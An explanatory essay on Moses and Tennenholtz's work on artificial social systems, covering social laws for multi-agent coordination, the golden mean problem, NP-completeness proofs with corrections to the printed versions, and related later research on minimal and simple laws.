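# Yoram Moses and Moshe Tennenholtz on artificial social systems

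## What the paper proposes and where it came from

An artificial social system is a set of restrictions on the behaviour of agents that share an environment, and it lets each agent pursue its own goals alongside the others. An agent here is anything that chooses actions there, such as a robot, a computer program or a person. In the 1995 article *Artificial Social Systems*, the computer scientists Yoram Moses and Moshe Tennenholtz argued that designers should work out these restrictions explicitly, before the agents start work. Moses is a professor of electrical engineering at the Technion in Haifa, where he studies distributed computing and the theory of what agents know. Tennenholtz is also a professor at the Technion, and his work combines computer science and game theory. His Technion profile lists artificial social systems first among his contributions.

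Moses and Tennenholtz start from three examples. In a large automated warehouse, fifty robots fetch and store products for tens of customers at a time. A trucking company lets each of its many branches schedule its own drivers and trucks, and those choices affect how well the company can meet demand later. On a major software project, many programmers write separate parts of the code, and how one part behaves depends on the others.

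In all three places, one agent can spoil what another is doing. The agents also act for different people. Two robots may be fetching for different customers, and two branches may be hauling for different clients. Earlier research on teams and organisations mostly looked for roles and lines of communication that would help a group reach one common goal. The warehouse robots have no such goal, only many separate errands to run on a shared floor.

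One remedy is central control, in which a single computer decides what each robot does and makes sure that no two collide. But the communication, synchronisation and processing required grow dramatically as agents and tasks multiply, and the whole system depends on the reliability of the central computer and its lines. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), a companion paper by Tennenholtz and Yoav Shoham of Stanford, adds a more practical objection. A Stanford project at the time planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in a building, with members of the department programming them individually. No single programmer would have controlled all the robots, and nobody would have wanted to reprogram them all whenever one joined or left.

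The opposite remedy lets every agent act as it likes and resolves conflicts once they arise. This is reasonable where conflicts do little harm and are easy to settle, but not where a collision wrecks two robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz also point out that without constraints set in advance, there may be so many conflicts that pleas swamp a central arbiter or the agents have to negotiate at every step.

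Moses and Tennenholtz propose something between central control and complete independence. Each agent acts individually, but the designer restricts what all of them may do so that their behaviour is compatible. The rule of the road is a familiar example. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots meet head-on, and each still chooses its own route without a central controller or any need to communicate. Shoham and Tennenholtz observe that the two extremes are also laws of a kind, since central control is a law that dictates every move and complete independence is a law that forbids nothing. Moses and Tennenholtz use the term "golden mean problem" for the problem of deciding how much to forbid between these extremes.

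### Plans and laws

In Moses and Tennenholtz's argument, a *plan*, or strategy, tells an agent what to do in each situation it can distinguish. A *social law* states which of the physically possible actions or strategies each agent may use. A plan is *guaranteed* if it reaches its goal whatever the other agents do within the law. This standard is demanding because the plan must work even under the most awkward behaviour the law permits, not just the likeliest. For example, if the law allows an agent waiting at a crossroads to drive forward at any moment, no other agent has a guaranteed plan for crossing safely, even if the waiting agent usually gives way.

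In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two agents start at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and each wants to reach the other's starting corner. They move at the same time, and if they land on the same square, they are stuck there for good. Each agent can go through either of the two empty corners, but the other might pick the same one, so neither has a plan that is guaranteed to work.

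If a law permits only clockwise moves, the two agents go round on opposite sides and both arrive after two steps. A law permitting only anticlockwise moves would work equally well. Each agent needs to know only which moves the other is forbidden to make, not where the other is heading.

### Why the designer should do the work first

Computation is *off-line* if the designer does it before the agents start work, and *on-line* if the agents do it while they are working. Moses and Tennenholtz treat the design of a law as mainly off-line, and they give three reasons.

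The designer usually has more computing resources than the agents. An agent on the warehouse floor has to choose its next action with little time and limited information, while a designer can let a computer run for as long as the project allows. This matters because many coordination problems are hard, including the basic problem of finding a law, which Moses and Tennenholtz prove to be NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find a solution, and most computer scientists suspect there is none. A designer may still solve a particular case, or come close enough, by trying candidates and checking them, which an agent in the middle of a delivery often can't do.

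Shoham and Tennenholtz add that planning goes on all the time, whereas a law has to be computed only once, as long as the system stays the same. They also argue that deriving a law need not be harder than planning, because the designer doesn't always have to simulate everybody's plans. For example, one can show that keeping to the right prevents head-on collisions without simulating anybody's choice of route. They acknowledge that finding a law can still be hard when the work is done off-line. If the time needed grows exponentially, that limits the size of system a designer can handle, even with plenty of time.

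The second reason, which Moses and Tennenholtz call perhaps the more important, is that a good law prevents many conflicts from arising. Once the designer has worked out the law, the agents no longer have to stop and resolve those conflicts each time.

Finally, the designer can still change the environment. If no good law exists for a road network, the designer can add traffic lights or alter the roads, and then look for a law again. Such changes are much harder to make once traffic is moving.

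Faster onboard computers would weaken the first of these reasons, and perhaps the second, because the robots could settle their conflicts more easily. They would not weaken the third, because the aisles would be just as narrow. All three reasons also depend on the designer knowing in advance roughly which agents will be present and what they will be able to do. Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that designers sometimes can't know this, either because the makeup of the agents is unknown beforehand or because it changes over time. For such cases they ask whether agents could arrive at a law among themselves by trial and error.

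### What remains for negotiation

Social laws don't remove the need for negotiation, because some conflict will remain. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, write that a social law "minimizes the chances of an on-line conflict". Moses and Tennenholtz give two reasons why it can't always prevent one. Designers cannot always consider every possible scenario in advance, and preventing a certain kind of conflict can be more burdensome than resolving it when it happens. For example, if two robots want the same shelf once a month, a rule that keeps them apart every day may be more trouble than resolving the monthly conflict.

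A comprehensive social system must therefore specify how agents handle the conflicts that do occur. Moses and Tennenholtz treat research on negotiation, deals and consensus as work on one component of a social system rather than as a competing approach. They treat communication as another component. Agents that have to talk need a common language, protocols for using it and conventions about when to communicate, and a designer can choose all of these off-line.

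*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) also notes the similarity between social laws and its own interaction protocols, both of which designers fix in advance. The difference, according to the paper, is that the designer of a social law assumes agents will obey it.

Moses and Tennenholtz say that practically every environment with many agents has a social system of some sort, whether designed or evolved. That is close to true by definition, because they count traffic rules, queues, languages and negotiation protocols as parts of a social system. One could reasonably dispute their other claim, that designers should treat the social system as a component in its own right, state it formally and work on it early.

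### From a boat on a lake to a body of law

Tennenholtz and Moses had begun with a different question. In *On Cooperation in a Multi-Entity Model* (1989), they asked when a group of agents can follow one joint plan that achieves everybody's goal. They described each robot, door or tool as a set of finite-state machines, which are always in one of a limited number of states and change state in response to the agents' combined actions. In their example, Alice, Bob and Chris are on the shore of a lake with a boat that needs at least two people to operate it and carries up to four. Alice and Bob want to reach X, and Chris wants to reach Y, a long way from X. The solution is for all three to row to Y, where Chris gets off, and for Alice and Bob to carry on to X.

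Tennenholtz and Moses proved that deciding whether such a joint plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve a PSPACE-complete problem using memory polynomial in the problem's size, and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. These include the NP-complete problems, so the 1989 problem is at least as hard as the 1995 problem of finding a law.

Part of the drop from PSPACE to NP comes from how the two models represent the problem, so the drop doesn't measure how much computation laws save. The 1989 model can describe many small machines briefly, so the number of joint states can grow exponentially with the length of the description. The 1995 model fixes the number of agents and lists each agent's states explicitly.

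The deeper change was that the designer looks for a social law instead of a plan. The plan for the boat fits one set of goals, which everyone knows. If Chris decides to go somewhere else, someone has to compute a new plan. A social law has to serve agents whose goals keep changing and who do not tell each other what those goals are.

The 1989 paper also considers agents that fail to follow a joint plan, a difficulty that Tennenholtz and Moses set aside in 1995 by assuming that agents obey. Alice and Bob would save effort by leaving Chris behind, so Tennenholtz and Moses defined joint plans that no group of agents could gain by abandoning. They also allowed for breakdowns. The boat plan may fail if one of the three breaks a hand, but a fourth traveller bound for X makes it safe against one such failure. Finally, they looked for strategies that bring every honest agent to its goal even when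 a limited number of others have announced false goals and may do anything at all.

The notion of an artificial social system appeared in a 1990 Weizmann Institute technical report, *Artificial Social Systems Part I: Basic Principles*. Tennenholtz completed his doctoral thesis there in 1991, with Moses as his adviser according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. In 1992 the pair published a paper on the computational side in the proceedings of a workshop on distributed artificial intelligence. *Multi-entity Models*, a later treatment of the older model, came out in 1993. Moses and Tennenholtz's 1995 article in the journal *Computers and Artificial Intelligence* builds on the report, the thesis and the workshop paper.

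### Who proposed social laws?

Those five years have made it unclear who deserves credit for the approach. Tennenholtz was at Stanford from 1991 to 1993, and he and Shoham published two conference papers on social laws in 1992, followed by a journal article in 1995. That article and Moses and Tennenholtz's paper appeared in the same year and plainly take the same approach.

Moses and Tennenholtz supply the general framework, which consists of a simple model of agents as automata, the golden mean problem, and a formal logic in which designers, manufacturers and agents can reason about what a law permits. Shoham and Tennenholtz give traffic laws for robots on a grid and prove that the robots avoid collisions and still travel efficiently. They also present a second general model, in which they identify conditions that make finding a law tractable.

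Shoham and Tennenholtz say the image of a society of agents under law is "not original to us". They describe it as implicit in many places in artificial intelligence, and say that Moses and Tennenholtz had already made it explicit. Moses and Tennenholtz likewise describe the papers with Shoham as work that uses and extends their own.

Later writers often describe the origin of the approach differently. Boella and van der Torre (2005), in *The Evolution of Artificial Social Systems*, attribute it to Shoham and Tennenholtz, though they use the name that Moses and Tennenholtz gave it. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, also say that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws. Fernandez and colleagues reverse the order, saying that Shoham and Tennenholtz introduced the concept and that Tennenholtz and Moses then extended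 it to mobile robots in 1992. For that extension they cite *On Traffic Laws for Mobile Robots*, which Moses and Tennenholtz's 1995 reference list credits to Shoham and Tennenholtz.

Some papers avoid this mistake. *Social laws in alternating time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) credits all three researchers, as does the 1996 negotiation paper, which traces the line of work back to 1989. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), which Tennenholtz wrote with Ronen Brafman, cites the two 1995 articles side by side. The mistake probably arose partly because the article with Shoham appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, a much more prominent journal. Judging by the documents, Moses and Tennenholtz made the explicit proposal in 1990, and Shoham and Tennenholtz contributed the traffic laws and the conditions for tractability.

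## Finding rules under which every agent can reach its goals

To find out whether a good law exists for a warehouse or a road, a designer needs an exact model of how the agents affect one another. Moses and Tennenholtz use a deliberately simple model, a *system of dependent automata*. It has two or more agents, each always in one of a finite number of states, which describe its situation from its own point of view. The system's *configuration* is the list of all the agents' current states. In state s, agent i can choose any action from a set Aᵢ(s). All the agents act at once, and each one's next state depends on the configuration and on everyone's actions.

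A goal is one of the agent's own states. A plan picks one action from Aᵢ(s) for every state s, so the agent's action depends only on its current state. A guaranteed plan must reach the goal from a given starting state, wherever the other agents start. A social law replaces each set Aᵢ(s) with a subset A′ᵢ(s). When the law removes actions, an agent's plan has to cope with fewer actions by the others, but it also has fewer to choose from.

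The definitions are strict enough that no social law solves even a small version of the paper's crossroads example. Two cars on crossing roads each start in the state *waiting*, where they can stay or go. A car that goes alone gets across, but if both go at once, they crash. Each car needs permission to go from *waiting*, and if both have it, both may go at once.

With a traffic light that is green for one road, red for the other, and changes at every step, each car has two waiting states, *red* and *green*, and the law can forbid "go" in *red*. The plan "go on green, stay on red" is then guaranteed to succeed within two steps. The light only puts the cars on the two roads in different states, which lets the law restrict one without restricting the other.

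### Four standards for a law

Moses and Tennenholtz list four standards that a designer might want the system to meet under the law:

- (a) Every agent has a guaranteed plan for each of its goals.
- (b) Standard (a) holds, and the plans are efficient, meaning that they don't take too many steps.
- (c) Standard (a) holds, and agents can compute the plans in polynomial time.
- (d) Both (b) and (c) hold. Moses and Tennenholtz call such a system *social*.

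For a fixed number of agents, (b) adds little to (a) if "efficient" only means a polynomial number of steps. If a configuration could recur before the agent reached its goal, the other agents could repeat the same behaviour forever, and the plan would not guarantee the goal. So a guaranteed plan never takes more steps than there are configurations, and that number is polynomial when the number of agents is fixed.

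Standard (c) requires much more. Suppose one agent passes through states x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, choosing "true" or "false" in each. A second agent stays in a state that represents a condition, such as "x₁ is true or x₃ is false". The first agent reaches its goal once one of its choices meets the condition. It can't see which condition it faces, so its plan is guaranteed to work only if its choices meet every possible condition. Finding such choices is a classic NP-complete problem, so a guaranteed plan can exist even when the agent has no practical way to find it.

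Theorem 2.1 covers only standard (a). It concerns the problem of finding a law, if one exists, under which every agent has a guaranteed plan from each of its starting states to each of its goals. Moses and Tennenholtz prove that this problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents, two or more. They write that each agent "can devise" these plans, but they prove only that the plans exist.

### Checking a law

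The first half of the proof shows that a computer can check a proposed law quickly. The designer proposes the law along with a plan for every pair of starting state and goal. This takes little space, because a plan is a table with one action per state, and an agent with m states has at most m² pairs. To check a plan, the computer works backward from the goal:

1. Mark as good every configuration in which the agent is already in its goal state.
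2. For each unmarked configuration, combine the action in the plan with every action that the law allows the other agents. If all the combinations lead to good configurations, mark this one as good too.
3. Repeat until a full pass adds no new marks.
4. Accept the plan if every initial configuration with the agent in the given starting state is good.

Step 2 of the printed proof mentions only the action that the plan selects. But the plan has to succeed against every legal action of the other agents, so the computer must try all of those actions.

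At the crossing with the light, the computer first marks every configuration in which this car is already across. It then marks the configuration in which this car has a green light and the other has a red one, because this car goes and the law requires the other to stay. Next it marks the reverse configuration, because this car stays and, whatever the other does, will have a green light and a clear crossing at the next step. Without the law, the other car could drive through a red light, so the computer would mark neither of these two configurations.

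Each pass adds at least one mark, so there can't be many more passes than configurations. With n agents of m states each, there are mⁿ configurations. If n is fixed, this number is polynomial in m, and so is the time for the whole check.

### Why finding a law is hard

The second half of the proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into the problem of finding a law, so a fast method for finding laws would also solve 3-SAT quickly. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The parts of a clause, such as x and not-z, are its *literals*.

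Moses and Tennenholtz build a system with two identical agents. Both start in the same state, and each has one goal state for every clause and one failure state. An action (c, l) is an attempt to reach the goal for clause c using l, a literal in that clause. Each agent moves once and then stays put. Both fail if their literals contradict each other, as x and not-x do, or if they choose the same clause with different literals. Otherwise, each reaches the goal it chose.

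One example has two clauses, c1 = "x or y" and c2 = "not-x or y". The table gives the result for each pair of actions.

| First agent / second agent | (c1, x) | (c1, y) | (c2, not-x) | (c2, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(c1, x)** | succeed | fail | fail | succeed |
| **(c1, y)** | fail | succeed | succeed | succeed |
| **(c2, not-x)** | fail | succeed | succeed | fail |
| **(c2, y)** | succeed | succeed | fail | succeed |

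Making x and y both true satisfies both clauses, so there should be a law that works. In the printed proof, the law allows every action whose literal is true, here (c1, x), (c1, y) and (c2, y). Moses and Tennenholtz say that no agent can then reach the failure state, but both agents fail if one chooses (c1, x) while the other chooses (c1, y). Under this law, neither agent has a guaranteed plan for c1.

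An easy repair is for the law to allow only one true literal per clause, for example (c1, y) and (c2, y). Agents that choose the same clause then choose the same literal, and two true literals never contradict each other, so every combination succeeds and the theorem stands.

The other direction of the proof turns a law that works into a choice of true and false that satisfies the formula. Under such a law, the first agent has a guaranteed action (c, l) for any clause c, and the second has some allowed action for the same clause. The first agent's action must succeed against it, so by the same-clause rule the two literals must be the same. This holds for every action for c that either agent may use, so the law leaves both agents with the same single literal for c. Literals for different clauses can't contradict each other, because one agent might choose the first clause while the other chooses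 the second. Making all these literals true therefore satisfies the formula.

The same-clause rule causes the slip in the printed proof, but the construction needs it. The four clauses "x or y", "x or not-y", "not-x or y" and "not-x or not-y" can't all be true at once. Without the rule, a law could let the first agent use only x and not-x and the second only y and not-y. The first agent's literals would never contradict the second's, so both agents could reach all four goals even though the formula has no solution.

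### Plans that use history

In Theorem 2.2, a plan can depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far, and a social law restricts plans instead of actions. Memory can then replace a traffic light. At the crossing without a light, the law could require the first car to go at once and the second to stay for one step and then go. The second car is in the state *waiting* at both steps, so a law of the earlier kind could not have required it to stay at one and go at the other.

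Moses and Tennenholtz require these plans to take a polynomial number of steps, and they prove that finding a law is again NP-complete. The 3-SAT construction still works because its agents move only once and have no history to use. Checking a law is harder than before because a table of responses to every possible history could be exponentially long.

They avoid this problem by treating a law as one prescribed plan for each pair of start and goal. The other agents can then behave in only as many ways as there are combinations of their starts and goals. One other agent with ten states can behave in at most 100 ways, and a computer can simulate the plan against each.

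Restricting laws to this form doesn't change whether a working law exists. If a looser law works, the designer can keep one guaranteed plan for each pair and forbid the rest, because a plan that succeeds against many behaviours also succeeds against fewer. Agents can also look up their plans instead of computing them, which satisfies standard (c). But they lose most of their freedom, since they choose only where to go and the law determines how they get there. This is close to the central control that Moses and Tennenholtz wanted to avoid, although the designer exercises all of it in advance.

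### Is trial and error feasible?

Moses and Tennenholtz call Theorem 2.1 "fairly positive", because easy checking often makes off-line trial and error feasible.

The check takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents, but the number of agents is the exponent. Two agents with ten states each have 100 configurations. Fifty such agents, the number of robots in the paper's warehouse, have 10⁵⁰. A computer that examined a billion billion configurations a second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to go through them once.

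Guessing blindly is impractical even for two agents. If each agent has ten states and four actions in each state, a law can allow any combination of at least one action per state. That gives 15 options for each state and 15²⁰, or about 3 × 10²³, possible laws. A designer would also want to know whether a suitable law exists before rebuilding the road, and failed guesses can't show that none does.

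Later researchers use better search methods. Wu and colleagues look for the most profitable law when only the agents know what each restriction costs them. This problem is NP-hard, but they translate it into integer linear programming, for which industry already has powerful solvers. *Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (2025) describes how to check a law by using planning software to search for a counterexample, such as a collision or a deadlock. If there is none, the law works. The software needs only one copy of the variables for each agent and one shared copy, or 51 copies for fifty robots, rather than a list of all the configurations. The search can still take exponential time, because planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete in general.

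Fernandez and colleagues reduce the work differently, in environments where actions have random effects. They first compute each agent's best actions as if the others were following a fixed default, such as doing nothing. They then look for the worst result that combinations of those actions can produce. This leaves fewer actions to examine but the same set of shared states. Their grid experiments involve only two agents.

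So Moses and Tennenholtz's optimism is reasonable for a few agents, and perhaps for larger groups whose interactions have a structure that software can exploit. But Theorem 2.1 gives no reason to expect trial and error to work for fifty robots that can all interfere with one another.

### Shoham and Tennenholtz's model

Shoham and Tennenholtz use a model that does not require listing configurations. All agents have the same states and actions and obey the same law. An agent's state, its action and the law in force determine a set of possible next states. A stricter law never adds states to this set and may remove some. For example, a car turning left may complete the turn or crash, but under suitable traffic rules it can only complete the turn.

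The calculation therefore does not depend on the number of agents. However, someone has to know beforehand how each law affects the results of each action, which is much of what a designer using dependent automata would have to work out.

Shoham and Tennenholtz call certain states *focal*. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that always leads from the first to the second. Each focal state can be a start or a destination, so an agent that reaches one goal can then pursue another.

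Finding a useful law is NP-complete here too, and the proof again uses 3-SAT. Each clause becomes a step along a corridor, and an agent can take a step using literal l only if the law forbids the action for not-l. The agent can therefore reach the end only if the law's prohibitions make at least one literal true in every clause.

Shoham and Tennenholtz then look for easier cases. They first limit the number of transitions from each state to roughly log m, where m is the number of states. The problem remains NP-complete. It becomes polynomial if three further restrictions all hold:

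- The number of focal states is fixed.
- Between any two focal states, some legal plan always passes through the same sequence of states.
- Some legal plan between them takes no more than roughly log m / log log m steps.

If any one of these restrictions is dropped, the problem is NP-complete again. The limit on steps keeps the number of paths small. For example, if we ignore constant factors and take logarithms to base 2, an agent with 65,536 states has 16 transitions from each state and plans of 4 steps. That gives 16⁴, or 65,536, paths, and a computer can try them all. But a robot can't get far across a warehouse in four steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz expect the restrictions to be reasonable in some interesting applications, but they don't say how often.

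Their other easy case looks more natural. A robot's state often consists of several components, such as its location, its orientation and the position of its arm. Suppose there are roughly log m components, each with a fixed number of states, and only a fixed number of laws affect each one. Then there are few enough candidate laws for a computer to list and check them all in polynomial time. However, that time is polynomial in the number of complete states, and adding ten two-state components multiplies that number by 1,024.

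### Complexity results from 2025

In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2025) look for the law that forbids the fewest actions. In their example, three factories must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. Assigning each factory its own day takes six bans. Three bans are enough if they stop the first factory from dumping on day one, the second on day two, and the third on day three.

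In general, each bad outcome is a combination of actions, and the law must forbid at least one action from every such combination. This is the vertex cover problem for hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Checking a law takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. A fast algorithm can find a law with at most k times the minimum number of bans, where k is the number of agents. For the factories, that is at most three times the minimum. Guaranteeing a noticeably better result is also NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, a widely studied assumption, is true.

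The difficulty has a different source from the one in Theorem 2.1. Shi and Naumov call a law useful if it prevents the bad outcomes, even if agents can no longer reach any goals. A law that forbids everything is useful in this sense, so finding a useful law is trivial, and the hard part is finding one with few bans. Moses and Tennenholtz's problem is hard even with no limit on the number of bans, because every agent must still be able to reach each of its goals.

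Shi and Naumov also consider laws that may not prevent a bad outcome but ensure that someone is responsible if it happens. In the factory example, it is enough to ban the first factory from dumping on day one. If the fish still die, either the first factory has broken the law or the other two are responsible, because each of them could have kept the fish alive by dumping on day one. Finding the smallest law of this type is also NP-hard, and nearly as hard to approximate.

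Designing a law takes far more computation when the law can respond to history and the designer states its purpose in temporal logic, a formal language for what happens over time. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (2025) includes a two-agent crossing where the law itself acts as the traffic light, alternating between two states that each forbid one agent to go. For laws that respond to history, the known method can take exponential, doubly exponential or even longer time, depending on how often the stated purpose switches between "some strategy" and "every strategy". Limiting the cost of the bans at each step doesn't raise this upper bound on time. If the designer wants to minimise the average cost over time, there may be no best law, but for some purposes a computer can find one whose cost is as close to the lower limit as the designer likes.

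## Deciding how much to forbid

A law that lets every agent reach its goals can still be stricter than it needs to be, so a designer has to decide how much to forbid. Each restriction takes an option away from an agent but lets the others plan on the assumption that the agent won't use it. Moses and Tennenholtz write that an agent has many strategies under a very liberal law, but few are reliable because the other agents can do so many things. They also write that a very strict law makes collisions rare but may leave agents without the actions they need to get anything done.

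Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give an example of a law that is too strict. Suppose cars may enter a junction only when the crossing road is free. There will be no accidents, but two cars that arrive together may wait for each other forever. If the law makes cars take turns instead, there are still no accidents and both cars get across.

No law can serve every goal an agent might have. One agent may want to damage another, or to get on a bus without waiting in line. The designer therefore chooses a set of *socially acceptable goals*, the goals that every agent should be able to attain. A rule that passengers must queue stops people from pushing in, but it gives weaker or more polite passengers fair service. In Theorem 2.1, all the agents' goals count as acceptable.

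### The basic golden mean problem

In Definition 3.1, Moses and Tennenholtz state a simple version of the golden mean problem. A fixed number n of agents, two or more, share the same set S of possible strategies, and each agent chooses one strategy, once. For every socially acceptable goal g, a payoff function u_g gives a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well an agent with that goal does, given its own strategy and everyone else's.

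The designer sets a threshold e, also between 0 and 1, and looks for a set S′ of allowed strategies, the same for every agent, that meets this condition:

For every goal g, there is a strategy s in S′ such that u_g(s, σ) ≥ e for every σ in S′ⁿ⁻¹.

Here σ is a list of allowed strategies, one for each of the other n − 1 agents. In words, each goal needs at least one allowed strategy that yields e or more whatever allowed strategies the other agents use.

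For example, suppose two robots meet in an aisle, and their only goal is to get past each other. Each can keep to its own right, keep to its own left, or stop. If they choose the same side, they pass easily. If one stops, the other can squeeze by, which is worth half as much. The table gives the payoff to the robot whose strategies are listed down the left side.

| Own strategy / other robot's strategy | Right | Left | Stop |
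|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Left** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no law, every row contains a 0, so a robot can't guarantee itself more than 0. If the law allows only Right, each robot is guaranteed 1. If it allows Right and Stop, a robot that keeps right gets 1 or 0.5, depending on what the other does, so it is guaranteed only 0.5. The law {Right, Stop} therefore solves the problem for e = 0.5 but not for e = 1. {Left} and {Left, Stop} give the same guarantees as {Right} and {Right, Stop}, which illustrates Moses and Tennenholtz's remark that a problem will usually have many acceptable solutions.

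### Why the problem is hard in general

Moses and Tennenholtz show in Theorem 3.2 that deciding whether a suitable set S′ exists is NP-complete in the number of strategies and goals. If the number of goals is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. They prove this for two agents and say that the case of any other fixed number of agents is similar.

Checking a proposed law is easy. Each goal has a payoff table like the one above. The computer crosses out the rows and columns of the forbidden strategies, then looks for a row in which every remaining number is at least e. (The printed proof looks for a row containing only 1s, which is the right test only when e = 1.)

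To show that finding a law is hard, Moses and Tennenholtz translate SAT into the golden mean problem. SAT is the general form of 3-SAT, with clauses of any length. Each literal becomes a strategy and each clause becomes a goal. An agent pursuing a clause gets 1 if its literal is in that clause and the other agent hasn't chosen the opposite literal. Otherwise it gets 0. The threshold is 1. For the clause "x or y", the table is:

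| Own strategy / other agent's strategy | x | y | not-x | not-y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **y** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **not-x** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **not-y** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no law, no row consists entirely of 1s. If the law forbids not-x and not-y, the rows for x and y both do.

In general, if some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, the law can allow exactly the literals that assignment makes true. Every clause then contains an allowed literal whose opposite is forbidden, so an agent pursuing any clause is guaranteed a payoff of 1.

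Conversely, suppose some law works. For each clause, it must allow a literal from that clause that yields a payoff of 1 against everything allowed, so it must forbid the opposite literal. If we choose one such literal for each clause, no two of them can be opposites, because the law allows all of them. Making them all true therefore satisfies the formula.

This proof doesn't need the same-clause rule from the proof of Theorem 2.1, because both agents have the same allowed strategies. If a law allows both x and not-x, either agent can block the other.

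### When there are only a few goals

The second half of the theorem relies on a law never needing to allow more than one strategy per goal. For each goal, the designer can keep one strategy that guarantees at least e and forbid the rest without weakening any guarantee, as with the plans in Theorem 2.2.

A designer with k goals therefore only has to check sets of at most k strategies. With 20 strategies and 3 goals, there are 20 sets of one strategy, 190 of two and 1,140 of three, for a total of 1,350. Checking every non-empty set would mean checking 1,048,575. But the number of sets grows quickly with the number of goals. With 100 strategies, the maximum is 166,750 checks for three goals and about 19 trillion for ten.

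Moses and Tennenholtz also argue that when agents already at work get in each other's way and look for a compromise, they are solving a small golden mean problem. If the agents can get into arbitrary conflicts, finding a compromise will in some cases be computationally intractable. Moses and Tennenholtz take this as a further reason to prevent conflicts at the design stage.

The theorem supports this conclusion only for conflicts that involve many goals. Two robots that meet in an aisle have two current goals between them, and if they tell each other those goals, the second half of the theorem applies. They could still have too many strategies to search in the time available. If a strategy is a complete plan, an agent with ten states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰ strategies, or more than a million. The payoff table for two such agents has about a trillion entries for each goal.

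### Social routines

The case with few goals led Moses and Tennenholtz to a practical design method. Agents often build complicated behaviour from a few basic tasks, such as moving to a neighbouring location or putting down an object. The designer can write a *primitive routine* for each task and require agents to use only these routines. A set of routines is *social* if an agent following any of them is sure to complete its task, as long as the other agents also keep to routines in the set.

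Their example is filling a glass with water. The obvious routine is to go to the sink and fill the glass, but a weak or slow agent might never reach the tap. In the social version, the agent joins a queue and uses the sink when its turn comes, so everyone eventually gets water. Traffic laws work similarly. They mostly cover a few kinds of situation, such as junctions and overtaking, and leave drivers to plan their own journeys.

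The agents also save work, because an agent that combines social routines doesn't have to check whether its overall plan is social. The designer has already made sure of that. Moses and Tennenholtz think this would be especially valuable for programmers on a large project, since it is extremely hard to verify that many processes running at once work as intended.

The designer's check may be harder than the small number of routines suggests. Suppose one robot takes the only glass and joins the queue, while the robot at the sink is waiting for a glass. Each has followed a sensible routine, but neither will ever get any water. So the designer has to consider every order and combination in which agents might use the routines. Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover these combinations, because its agents choose a strategy only once, so it motivates the method without proving that it is easy to apply.

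### Laws that forbid no more than necessary

At a threshold of 0.5, {Right} and {Right, Stop} are equally good solutions under Definition 3.1, even though only {Right, Stop} lets a robot stop for a reason the designer never thought of, such as a loose wheel. The quick method for a few goals cannot find {Right, Stop}, because with one goal it checks only sets of one strategy.

The designer could protect stopping by adding a goal that requires it. Suppose robots must also be able to pick up a dropped parcel, a goal for which Stop yields 1 and any other action yields 0. Every solution must then include Stop, and the highest threshold any law can meet falls from 1 to 0.5. However, the added goal protects only the uses of stopping that the designer foresees.

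Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a more general answer. They call a law *useful* if each agent has a strategy guaranteed to achieve each of its goals and safety conditions, such as avoiding collisions, always hold. A useful law is *minimal* if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. If we count a payoff of at least 0.5 as reaching the goal, {Right, Stop} is minimal, because also allowing Left would destroy the guarantee. {Right} is not minimal, because the designer can also allow Stop without losing the guarantee. {Left, Stop} is minimal too, so a designer may need another reason to choose between minimal laws.

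Moses and Tennenholtz illustrate the idea with robots moving around a ring of stations. If every robot always moves clockwise, none collide and each reaches every station, but they have no choices left. A minimal law gives them more freedom. A robot may always move clockwise, may stay put if the station directly behind it is empty, and may move backwards if the two stations behind it are empty.

Robots need sensors to follow this law, but not to keep moving clockwise. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore propose *simplicity* as another standard. A law is simpler if it requires agents to distinguish fewer kinds of situation. They give the example of overtaking on a country road. Allowing it is reasonable if drivers can see oncoming cars, but at night, with unreliable headlamps, it may be better to forbid it altogether. They prove that no law for the ring is both simple and minimal.

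More freedom can also upset plans that used to work. In another of their examples, two agents can each choose a or b, and they fail only if the first chooses b while the second chooses a. A law that limits the first agent to a is useful, and so is having no law, since the first agent can safely choose a and the second can safely choose b. But if the designer lifts the restriction, a second agent that keeps choosing a may fail, because the first can now choose b.

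Deciding whether a law can be relaxed is hard as well. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a useful law would remain useful if it allowed one more action in one state. This result concerns agents that act over many steps, as in the automata of Theorem 2.1. In the proof, the extra action lets one agent behave in any of several ways, and the other agent can find out which only by acting. The other agent then needs a plan that works in every case, and deciding whether one exists is itself hard.

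Relaxing a law one action at a time can also stop too soon, because allowing two actions together may work where allowing either alone fails. The problem is easier when the designer starts with one fixed plan for each of two agents, and each agent's goal is to follow its plan. A polynomial-time algorithm then finds a minimal law, which forbids each agent only the actions that would stop the other from following its plan.

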